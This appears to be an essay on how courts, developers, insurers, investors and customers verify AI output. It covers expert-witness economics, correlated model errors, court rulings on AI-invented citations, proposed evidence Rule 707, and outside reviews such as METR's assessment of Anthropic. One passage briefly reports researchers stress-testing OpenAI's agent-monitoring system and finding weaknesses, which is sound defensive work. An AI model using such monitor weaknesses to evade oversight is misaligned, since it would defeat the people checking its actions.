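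Posner (1999), then a federal appeals judge, argued in *The Law and Economics of the Economic Expert Witness* that reputation keeps many economic expert witnesses honest, despite the common complaint that they are "hired guns". Economists who regularly testify want more work, and a judge who criticises one of them in a published opinion can end that person's career as a witness. Academics also have a publication record, which the opposing lawyer will search for anything that contradicts their testimony.

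The argument that reputation keeps expert witnesses honest resembles DeAngelo's argument that large audit firms have more to lose from a scandal, and it has a similar weakness. Judges and juries want accurate experts, but lawyers choose the experts and may prefer those known for being persuasive. Most lawsuits also settle, so much expert work never reaches a judge. And reputation doesn't stop a lawyer from looking for an honest expert who already holds a convenient opinion.

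### Two partisans or one neutral

Economists have given two reasons why a court might learn more from rival partisans than from one neutral expert. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published the first in 1986. In their model, the parties can hide facts but cannot lie about them, because the judge can verify whatever they disclose. A shrewd judge holds a party's silence against it. If a loss of more than $10 million would be easy to prove and the plaintiff doesn't prove one, the judge assumes that the loss is smaller.

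A less shrewd judge can still reach the right decision if the parties want opposite things. Suppose the true loss is $8 million. If the judge leans towards $10 million, the defendant gains by producing facts that lower the figure, and if the judge leans towards $6 million, the plaintiff gains by producing facts that raise it. This works only if the parties know the facts and the judge can verify them. A judge can confirm that a cited article does not exist, but may be unable to tell whether a forecast of lost sales is reasonable. And if both sides rely on AI systems that miss the same fact, neither can disclose it.

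The second reason, from a 1999 paper by Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, is about the effort of finding evidence. Suppose one search could find evidence for the plaintiff and another could find evidence for the defendant. Each costs $1,000 and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Evidence on one side changes the court's decision, but evidence on both sides cancels out. The court cannot observe effort, so it can only pay according to the decision.

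A single investigator who earns a bonus for changing the decision will change it 40 per cent of the time with one search and 48 per cent with two. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the bonus must be at least $12,500 to make it worthwhile. With two advocates, each rewarded only if their own side wins, a bonus of about $4,200 is enough, because a search raises each advocate's chance of winning from zero to 24 per cent. On average, the court pays the investigator $6,000 and the two advocates a total of $2,000 for the same work.

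Advocates also hide whatever hurts their side, and a neutral expert may work hard out of professional pride. AI further weakens the argument for advocates if it makes searching cheap. At $10 a search, the investigator would need a bonus of only $125, and the saving from using advocates would hardly matter. Two experts would then be useful mainly because one may notice the other's mistakes.

### Five experts or one model

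Like a borrower shopping for a credit rating, a party can mislead a court by choosing among honest experts. Suppose honest estimates of a plaintiff's loss centre on the true figure of $10 million, with a standard deviation of $2 million. Each side consults five experts and hires the one with the most favourable estimate. If the estimates follow a normal distribution, the highest of five lies on average 1.16 standard deviations above the centre and the lowest equally far below it:

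plaintiff's expert = 10 + 1.16 × 2 = $12.3 million

defendant's expert = 10 − 1.16 × 2 = $7.7 million.

The court hears two experts who are almost $5 million apart, although nobody has lied, and it never hears the other eight.

If the court splits the difference, the award still averages $10 million, with a standard deviation of about $0.95 million around the true loss. A single neutral expert picked at random would have a standard deviation of $2 million, because no second estimate would offset that expert's error. Averaging all ten estimates would reduce it to about $0.63 million. Posner suggested making lawyers name every expert they had approached, which would at least show the jury how many each side had tried.

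The result depends on both sides searching equally hard. If a rich plaintiff consults twenty experts and the defendant can afford only one, the estimates they present average $13.7 million and $10 million respectively, and the court awards $11.9 million on average.

Suppose the experts rely on the same AI model, so they share part of their error. The table assumes that each individual estimate is as accurate as before and that the court still splits the difference.

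| Correlation between experts' errors | Average gap between the two sides | Typical error of the award (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4.7 million | $0.9 million |
| 0.5 | $3.3 million | $1.6 million |
| 0.75 | $2.3 million | $1.8 million |
| 1 | None | $2.0 million |

With each row, the experts seem to agree more, but the award becomes less accurate. In the last row, both experts might put the loss at $12 million, so the court would see no disagreement to investigate and would learn no more from two experts than from one.

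An accurate enough model would make up for this. If its errors had a standard deviation below about $0.95 million, the court would do better with everyone using it than with ten independent experts. A party harmed by a shared error also has a reason to challenge it. If the model overstates the loss by $2 million, the defendant would gain up to $2 million by proving it, which could pay for a good deal of human work. But the defendant has to suspect the error, and someone must still be able to estimate the loss without the model.

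The gap between the two sides' estimates may also remain because the same model can give different answers to different questions. If its answers varied as much as the experts' estimates, a plaintiff who ran it a hundred times and kept the highest answer would get an estimate of about $15 million, while a defendant who kept the lowest would get about $5 million. Another run costs very little, whereas another expert may charge thousands of dollars for an opinion.

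### How judges screen experts

Before a jury hears an expert, a US judge can decide whether the testimony is good enough. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets people qualify as experts through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education. The party that offers the expert must also show that the testimony more likely than not meets four requirements:

- (a) It will help the judge or jury decide the facts.
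- (b) It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- (c) It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- (d) It applies them reliably to the case.

The rule builds on *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The court told judges to ask, among other things, whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it errs and whether experts in the field accept it. Some states, including New York, instead use the older *Frye* test, which depends mainly on acceptance in the field.

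Judges have to answer these questions without being experts themselves. *The gatekeeper's dilemma*, by Peruzzi and Cevolani, studies how judges exclude economists and describes a choice between judging only whether a method is reliable in general and also checking whether the expert applied it correctly. The first is easier, but a sound method can produce a wrong figure if the expert uses the wrong data. Under requirement (d), judges must also check the application. In practice, they depend heavily on the other side's expert to point out errors.

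The *Daubert* questions also depend on a field having skilled practitioners. Peer reviewers need enough skill to find faults, and a field's acceptance of a method is weak evidence if its members accept it because their software uses it. An error rate is more informative, but only if somebody measured it on similar cases with known answers.

### Experts appointed by the court

Rule 706 lets a federal judge appoint a neutral expert. The parties can suggest names, question the expert and still call their own witnesses. In most civil cases they also pay the fee, in shares the judge sets. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts*, which draws on its author's work as Judge Posner's damages expert in a patent case, calls this a solution that courts rarely use. A judge has to recognise the need early and find somebody suitable. Lawyers may also dislike a witness they did not choose, particularly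 one a jury is likely to believe.

In German civil courts, the judge normally selects the expert, often from specialists whom a chamber of commerce or similar body has examined and publicly certified. If the parties agree on a person, the court must appoint that person. The parties can object to an expert for bias, much as they can object to a judge. A statute sets the expert's hourly rates. A party may still hire a private expert to criticise the court-appointed expert's report.

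This system makes the expert more independent of the parties, since neither controls the expert's pay. However, an expert who wants further appointments may try to please judges, for instance by giving a clear answer where the evidence is ambiguous. The court also loses a rival expert's second opinion. In the damages example, one neutral expert's estimate is typically wrong by $2 million, about twice the error of the midpoint between the estimates of two carefully selected partisans.

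But if all experts used the same model, partisans would lose that advantage, and a neutral expert would be cheaper. A court could benefit more from appointing one who can do the analysis without that model. Posner proposed a compromise, borrowed from arbitration, in which the two sides' experts agree on a neutral third. That would help the court find someone competent, but two experts who trust the same software might well choose a third who trusts it too.

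### Experts who relied on AI

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, an order of 10 January 2025, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected an expert declaration drafted with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The plaintiffs were challenging a state law against deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images) in elections. Minnesota's attorney general defended the law with the declaration, by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies misinformation. It cited two articles that did not exist and named the wrong authors for a third.

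After the plaintiffs alleged that the declaration contained fabricated material, the attorney general's office asked Hancock about it, and he admitted the errors. He usually used reference software to check citations in academic articles but had not done so here. Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent and did not object to the use of AI for research. But she wrote that citing fake sources in a document signed under penalty of perjury "shatters his credibility with this Court". She excluded the declaration and refused to accept a corrected version.

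The plaintiffs also attacked the state's other expert, Jevin West, by quoting a book he had co-written in 2020. Posner expected this kind of attack to keep academics honest. It failed because West could have changed his mind in four years and the plaintiffs had left out a passage that undercut their point. The judge could settle this dispute by reading the book, but would have needed more knowledge to settle a similar one over a statistical model.

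*Matter of Weber*, a New York case from October 2024, concerned a trustee who had kept a property instead of selling it. According to Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, the objecting beneficiary's expert calculated what the trust would have earned by selling earlier and putting the money in an index fund. The expert had used Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, to cross-check the figures, but could not remember what he had asked it.

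eDiscovery Today's *Judge Used Copilot to Check Expert’s Work, Got 3 Different Answers* (2024) reported that Judge Jonathan Schopf tried an expert's damages calculation on Copilot and got three different answers. They ranged from about $948,000 to $951,000, a difference of roughly 0.3 per cent. Schopf also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for court. It replied that calculations for legal matters must meet strict standards, as quoted in ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output*. Schopf found the expert's damages evidence unreliable and wanted a *Frye* hearing before trial whenever an expert uses AI for such work.

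Schopf was right to distrust a calculation that the expert could not explain, but neither experiment shows whether Copilot's figure was correct. Repeating a question tests consistency, so a system that gave the same wrong answer three times would have passed. Recalculating the figure in a spreadsheet from past fund prices would have been a better check.

Newer rulings also mostly concern citations. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in California struck out part of an expert's declaration for the AI company Anthropic. Its lawyers had used Anthropic's model Claude to format a citation, and the model had given a real article the wrong title and authors. In *LeDouxx v. Outliers*, a federal court in Tacoma excluded an expert on 18 August 2026 for citing academic articles that AI had invented (NWSidebar, *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations*, 2026). A month earlier,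 the court had sanctioned the lawyer who hired the expert over dozens of inaccurate citations in at least five filings. Dyer, Karim and Park observe in *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025) that courts penalize worse lapses more heavily.

Lawyers now have reason to check their own experts. Provinzino suggested that lawyers may need to ask witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified the results. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise tells lawyers to review expert reports before filing them. *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* adds that lawyers probably must tell clients when an expert relies heavily on generative AI. These reviews should catch invented articles, but they are less likely to catch errors of analysis.

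In a 2026 Texas trial, survivors of an explosion at the Watson Grinding factory were suing the manufacturer 3M. The explosion killed three people, Koebler (2026) reported in *Show How 3M Is 0% at Fault*. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial*, the survivors' lawyers found the prompts that 3M's expert had given ChatGPT, including one that told it to "Show how 3M is 0% at fault for the explosion". The lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had produced more than 80 per cent of the expert's report.

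The jury found 3M 30 per cent responsible and awarded 24 survivors $61.5 million, according to *Harris County Jury Awards $61.5 Million to Survivors of Watson Grinding Explosion* (2026), a statement from the survivors' law firm, Arnold &amp; Itkin. Nobody can tell from the verdict how much the prompts influenced it. But the prompts gave the jury written evidence of what the expert had been trying to prove, which a phone call with a lawyer would not have left. Experts who learn from this case may simply word their prompts more carefully.

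In *Kohls* and the 3M case, opposing lawyers exposed the problem as part of their paid work, whereas a curious academic found Deloitte's invented sources partly by luck. But the errors that led courts to reject experts were again mostly easy to verify, so these cases don't show whether opponents also catch AI's errors of judgment.

### A proposed rule for evidence without an expert

Rule 702 covers experts who use AI, but it may not apply when no expert presents the output. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* gives the example of an AI diagnostic report, offered in a malpractice case, concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. Someone who ran the software without knowing how it works could present the report.

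The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. The rule, as quoted in UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, would cover machine-generated evidence "offered without an expert witness" that would fall under Rule 702, the rule on expert testimony, if a witness presented it. The judge would have to find that the evidence met requirements (a) to (d) of Rule 702. The output of basic scientific instruments would be exempt. The committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to seek public comment, with the Justice Department against, and the comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026.

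Critics disagreed about whether the rule was too early, too broad or too lenient. A few commentators saw no problem to solve yet (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026). One witness had searched for cases in which a party offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert and found none (U.S. Courts, *Jan. 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties already present AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both claims could be true, because older tools such as facial recognition are not generative AI, and many disputes never lead to a published opinion.

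Most commentators thought that "machine-generated" covered too much. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) supported the goal but argued that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A party might read it as permission to replace an expensive expert with cheap AI output. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth answered that "the status quo already allows this". Her reply is persuasive as long as judges apply the new test strictly. *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* explains that the American College of Trial Lawyers also supported the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

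The committee revised the draft in May 2026. The new version applies to "artificial intelligence" and requires a party to give its opponent reasonable notice. It keeps the four requirements, but a party must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests that show a low error rate. Under an explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, whether the opponent can access it, and whether the tests resembled the case at hand.

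The note in effect calls for an outside check. If courts enforced it, developers who wanted their systems' output to count as evidence would have a reason to pay for independent tests and open their systems to critics. But a system with a low average error rate can still have a high error rate on unusual cases, which are often the ones that end up in court.

Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* also points out that even if AI evidence passes the judge's test, the other side may have no expert to cross-examine at trial. The draft note suggests that opponents could use contradictory results or their own experts, and that judges could warn juries not to assume that a machine's output is reliable. These protections are weaker for a party that cannot afford an expert.

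Another proposal would treat AI output like a statement from a person who is not in court. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) presents an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, who wants to extend the hearsay rule to statements by AI. No current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. Under Bellin's approach, courts would exclude that testimony and other AI statements unless an exception applied. The committee had doubted that hearsay rules would help, since their usual remedy is to cross-examine the speaker. Even under Bellin's approach, a judge might still have to decide whether the output was trustworthy when a party relied on an exception.

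In late 2026 Rule 707 was still a draft. The committee had decided in May to consult technology experts before seeking comments again, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the committee opened its 15 October meeting in Boston with a panel on deepfakes, for which it is considering a separate rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the work on AI rules.

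### When AI sets the professional standard

Courts also need experts to explain what a competent professional would have done. In medical negligence cases, US courts have traditionally compared the defendant's conduct with customary practice. English courts have asked since 1957 whether a responsible body of doctors would have accepted what the defendant did. Witnesses usually know these standards from their own work. Michigan generally requires a witness on medical standards to have spent most of their working time in the year before the incident practising or teaching in the defendant's profession.

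Suppose an AI system misses a type of faint tumour that most radiologists would spot. If every hospital comes to accept the AI's readings, a truthful expert witness may have to say that competent hospitals follow the AI and would also have missed the tumour. The patient could then lose the case.

Some legal scholars think the law will push professionals to rely on AI. In 2018 Ryan Abbott argued that once computers are safer than people at a task, courts should judge people against a "reasonable computer". This would protect patients from doctors who ignore better advice. Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau warned in 2019 that malpractice law could eventually require doctors to rely on superior diagnostic software. Hospitals would then employ fewer doctors who could notice the software's errors or produce new data for training it. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau proposed changing the law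 to keep people meaningfully involved in diagnosis.

Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen described the opposite incentive in the same year. A doctor who follows unusual advice from an AI system and harms a patient risks liability for departing from standard care. Doctors are therefore legally safest using AI mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway. This incentive should slow the replacement of doctors, at least until following AI becomes standard care.

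Courts can also reject customary practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs did not carry radios. In 1974 Washington's supreme court found eye doctors negligent for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. In 2024 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US judges, approved a new summary for medical malpractice that also allows a finding that customary care was inadequate.

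So AI's output need not become the legal standard just because everybody uses it. But in both cases, the court could point to a better practice that was already available. A later biopsy can prove that the missed tumour existed, but not that a careful reader should have seen it on the earlier scan. Someone who still reads scans without AI could testify that a careful reader should have seen it. A different AI system might also flag the tumour, but a jury would then need to know how often that system raises false alarms.

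The risk varies by profession. Auditing has detailed written standards, so a court can compare an audit with those as well as with what other auditors do. A patient who sues the AI's developer instead of the doctor may be able to compare the product with a safer design, and would then need testimony from software engineers and statisticians more than from practising radiologists. Those experts would still need scans with reliable diagnoses to show that the other design was safer.

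## Who would pay privately for human verification

Courts pay for expertise only once there is a dispute. Long before then, four groups have money at stake if an AI system makes a mistake: AI developers, insurers, investors and lenders, and customers. All four already buy some human judgment. How much they buy depends on what a mistake costs them and whether they can use someone else's check. Most also have reasons to keep what they learn private.

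### What AI developers buy from experts

The American company Mercor recruits lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge AI models' answers, and sells their work mainly to the companies that build the models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, 70 per cent more than a year earlier, and about 91 per cent of it came from developers of general-purpose AI models. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises these figures, which the news site The Information took from a financial document. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell similar services.

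In November 2026 investors valued Mercor at $20 billion. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), an announcement by Mercor's chief executive, gives the number of experts in its network as more than five million. Mercor pays these experts about two thirds of its revenue, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. Divided equally among five million experts, that would be about $80 each, so only a small part of the network can be making a living from this work.

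A developer can afford expert judgment that no single customer would buy. Suppose a lawyer charges $200 to correct a clause that an AI system gets wrong in one contract in 10,000. A company with 1,000 contracts a year would avoid one error in ten years. A developer whose system drafts 10 million contracts a year could prevent 1,000 errors a year with the same correction. But the developer does not bear its customers' losses, and it loses business only if customers notice the errors or its scores fall behind a competitor's.

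Developers can also benefit from expertise that others bought, for instance by training on a rival's answers, so each has reason to keep its experts' work secret. Contracts for such work normally give the results to the client and forbid the experts to disclose them. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July.

The experts' judgments may not be an outside check, even if every expert is honest, because the developer commissions them, chooses the questions and decides whether anyone else sees the results. The developer also has a reason to train on good test questions instead of saving them for testing. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions with answers. If the developer trains on all of them, the system may answer nearly all correctly, but that would be little evidence of how it handles new ones. Setting 200 aside would preserve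 a fair test, but the developer would have paid for 200 answers it can't use for training.

Mercor is moving closer to providing an outside check. It now tests AI systems for companies that want to use them, and its fundraising documents list Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as customers. It expects to earn more from start-ups and large companies than from AI model developers by 2028. A bank that commissions a test has good reason to want accurate results. However, Mercor would be judging models for buyers while helping developers improve them, much like an audit firm that also sells consulting. Foody says serving both groups is an advantage because what Mercor learns from one helps it serve the other.

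The experts' share of this market may also shrink. In July Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor's chief executive had backed the start-up. Some researchers think such simulations could replace human feedback for certain tasks. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33 per cent to 56 per cent by 2030, which means that direct costs, mainly experts' pay, would fall from 67 per cent of revenue to 44 per cent.

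### Anthropic invites a reviewer

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the study for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free use of AI models, mostly for data analysis. If those were Anthropic's own models, METR's analysis depended partly on the company it was studying.

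Most of the METR team thought that Anthropic's models were probably gaining ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said that 1.3 or 3 times the earlier pace would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. This conflict between outside checking and secrecy is hard to avoid, because evidence of how a laboratory sped up its research can also show competitors how to do the same.

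According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR alone decided on its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information and controlled what evidence became public. METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic. In its public August report, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2, but in a private version that METR could read, it called a factor above 2 plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.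 In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that METR would probably have to stand aside under the independence rules for accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. But an evaluator known for its access to AI companies still depends on them to keep granting that access. METR has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta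 and Amazon, so losing one company would not end its work, but all five might prefer a more lenient evaluator.

A developer can also decline a review. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic did not submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

In November a House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted assessment. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on 4 December in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make the work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off. On the same day the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), asked for a confidential copy by 11 December in a letter with the same title. Sharing one would let someone besides METR judge the evidence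 while protecting Anthropic's secrets from competitors.

Since METR charged no fee, donors rather than Anthropic paid for most of this review. METR announced in its August *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Mercor's revenue over roughly the same length of time was almost nine times as large, though the comparison is loose because donors may pay out their commitments over several years. Donors' money also sometimes depends on the AI industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that Redwood Research, which investigated an incident involving OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. The next wave of such grants depends on AI companies selling shares to the public.

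Developers gain more directly from reviews that find faults they can fix. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI could repair those, whereas a finding that a company understated its speed mainly benefits the public. Neither kind of review shows a hospital how often an AI system misreads scans, and the people who do both kinds understand AI but are not radiologists.

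### Insurers that exclude AI and insurers that test it

An insurer loses money when a customer's AI system makes an error that leads to a claim. The insurer can test the system, require the customer to have the work checked, or refuse to cover AI.

Several insurers have prepared to refuse coverage for AI-related claims. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general business liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, that applies to any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone. Hamilton Select wrote one for professional liability policies that applies to the insured's own use of generative AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to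 offer policies with AI exclusions. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that time.

Many malpractice policies for doctors and lawyers don't mention AI. They generally cover careless professional work however the professional produced it, so insurers may be covering AI risks they have never priced. In England and Wales, solicitors' insurance must meet minimum terms that allow only a fixed list of exclusions, which did not include AI in 2025.

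If an insurance policy excludes losses from an AI's work even when a lawyer has reviewed it, the insurer has no reason to pay for a review. The law firm then bears the whole loss, which gives it more reason to check. But if the loss exceeds what the firm can pay, the client bears the rest.

Insurers fear many simultaneous losses more than a single large one. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It expects 10 claims a year, and if they are independent it will hardly ever see more than 25. Premiums of $1,500 per policy bring in $15 million, which is $5 million more than the claims in an average year. If all 10,000 customers use the same AI system, and the only risk is a fault that hits them all at once, the insurer still averages 10 claims a year. But it has none in most years, and one year in a thousand it owes $10 billion.

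Some insurers nevertheless sell cover for AI. In April 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Armilla assesses a customer's system before insuring it. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, in which case the policy could pay out. Someone therefore has to measure both figures by comparing the chatbot's answers with correct ones. A shop's staff can do this for questions about opening hours, but checking legal advice requires lawyers.

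An insurer can afford such measurements more easily than most customers can. If it covers 1,000 companies that each have 1,000 contracts a year, the $600,000 test of a contract-drafting system described earlier costs 60 cents a contract. The insurer would probably keep the result secret, because rivals could use it to set their own prices.

Insurers have sometimes solved this problem by sharing the cost. US car insurers jointly fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new cars and publishes ratings. When drivers choose safer cars, claims fall for all the insurers. This arrangement works much better because people notice car crashes.

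### Pricing errors that nobody finds

Insurers base premiums on claims, and an error that nobody discovers does not lead to a claim. Leaving out the insurer's own costs,

premium = error rate × chance that an error leads to a claim × size of the claim.

Suppose two AI systems draft contracts, and every serious error costs the customer $10,000. System A makes more errors, but customers find more errors in system B's contracts, perhaps because system B marks its low-confidence clauses.

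| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts with a serious error | 2% | 1% |
| Chance that an error leads to a claim | 5% | 20% |
| Claims per 1,000 contracts | 1 | 2 |
| Premium per contract | $10 | $20 |
| Average harm per contract | $200 | $100 |

The insurer charges twice as much for B, which does half as much harm, because claims against B cost it more. Premiums would rank the systems correctly by harm only if errors in both were equally likely to lead to claims.

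Medical malpractice shows how few errors may lead to claims. In a study of New York hospital records from 1984, doctors and nurses read patients' files without waiting for anyone to complain, and identified 280 patients injured by negligent care. Russell Localio and colleagues reported in 1991 that eight of them had filed a malpractice claim, which implies a rate of about 1.5 per cent across the state. An insurer could commission the same kind of review for AI, but it would be paying to find harm that nobody was going to claim for.

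If AI replaces the people who used to notice errors, insurance claims may fall and bring premiums down, which customers could easily mistake for proof that the systems have become safer. Late discovery causes a similar problem because malpractice policies often cover only claims made while the policy is in force. A law firm's current insurer can therefore ignore an error that will surface in ten years, and the firm's insurer at that time may exclude AI.

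### Sellers that guarantee results

Catalini and colleagues expect sellers of AI services to compete by guaranteeing results. In what they call "Liability-as-a-Service", a firm's value depends on how well it can price, insure and warrant what its AI does, and absorb rare but very large losses.

A guarantee can in principle reveal quality to customers who cannot judge it themselves. Suppose two sellers promise to pay $10,000 for every serious error in a contract. If customers discover every error, a seller with an error rate of 2 per cent pays an average of $200 a contract, and one with a rate of 1 per cent pays $100. The better seller can offer the guarantee more cheaply, and the other would spend up to $100 a contract to halve its error rate.

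If customers discover only one error in twenty, the two sellers pay out $10 and $5. Halving the error rate now saves the seller only $5, although it still saves customers $100, so most of the incentive to check disappears. Paying $200,000 per discovered error would restore the incentive. But the seller would have to know how many errors go undiscovered, customers would be tempted to make false claims, and one fault affecting thousands of contracts could bankrupt the seller.

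A guarantee that pays for any serious error the customer finds in effect rewards checking. Sellers will probably prefer a guarantee that pays only after the customer has suffered a loss, because they would pay out less often, but it gives the customer no reason to pay a lawyer to look for errors beforehand.

A few existing guarantees resemble the proposal:

- Digital Diagnostics sells an AI system that detects eye disease caused by diabetes without a doctor reading the images. The company accepts liability for the system's diagnoses and carries malpractice insurance.
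- Intuit, which makes the tax software TurboTax, pays penalties and interest that result from its calculation errors. If another method produces a larger refund, it returns only the price of the software.
- Microsoft promised in 2023 to defend business customers against copyright claims over its AI's output, and other developers made similar promises.

In the last two cases, the seller pays much more for errors that someone else exposes. A tax office notices underpaid tax and a copyright owner may sue, but hardly anyone tells taxpayers that they paid too much. No comparable promise guarantees that a chatbot's general legal or medical advice is sound.

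Digital Diagnostics comes closest to what Catalini and colleagues describe, and its guarantee depends on human expertise. Before US regulators authorised its system in 2018, a trial enrolled 900 patients and compared the system's results with those of specialist human readers who had better images. The system detected about 87 per cent of cases that needed attention and correctly cleared about 91 per cent of the others. The company could estimate its risk because skilled people had established the right answers for a narrow task with a clear standard. A firm that guaranteed business strategy would have to wait years to see how each strategy turned out, and then argue over whether a failure was due to the strategy or to bad luck.

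### Investors and lenders

Lenders have long wanted someone to verify a borrower's accounts. The economist George Benston found that outside auditors examined the accounts of about 82 per cent of companies on the New York Stock Exchange in 1926, before federal law required audits. In 2011 Michael Minnis compared audited and unaudited private companies in the US, where such companies can usually choose whether to have an audit. Audited companies paid lower interest rates, and lenders gave more weight to their accounts when setting the rate. Sounder companies may be more likely to choose an audit, so the audit may not explain all of the difference.

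A company can easily recover the cost of an audit through lower interest on its debt. If the audit costs $25,000 a year and the company has borrowed $5 million, a rate cut of half a percentage point is enough. A bank making a large loan can also require an audit, whereas a small shareholder in a listed company would rather let others pay. Neither necessarily gets a thorough audit, because the company being audited usually chooses and pays the auditor.

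Lenders and investors could demand human verification of AI's work, but mainly where errors threaten their own money. A bank cares whether AI has overstated the value of a borrower's factory, but if it lends to a hospital, it cares about tumours the AI missed only if patients might sue or leave.

An investor buying an entire AI company has a stronger reason to test its product. Suppose the investor plans to pay $100 million for a company whose system reads medical scans, and would be overpaying by $30 million if the system were much less accurate than claimed. A $600,000 test is worthwhile if it has more than a 2 per cent chance of revealing the problem. If the system fails the test, the investor drops the deal and usually has to keep the result confidential, so patients don't hear about it and the next bidder has to pay for the same test.

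Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, are unusual in wanting to publish bad news. An investor who has bet $20 million against a company gains about $4 million if its shares drop by a fifth, which could pay for many specialists. But short sellers also profit from false alarms, so others have to be able to check their evidence. They have little reason to examine a product that is a tiny part of a giant company's business, because even a serious fault might not move the company's share price.

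### What customers pay for

Customers have the most to lose from a bad contract or diagnosis, and some pay extra for human involvement. They may be paying for someone to talk to, someone to blame, or the feeling that a person has considered their case, rather than for accuracy.

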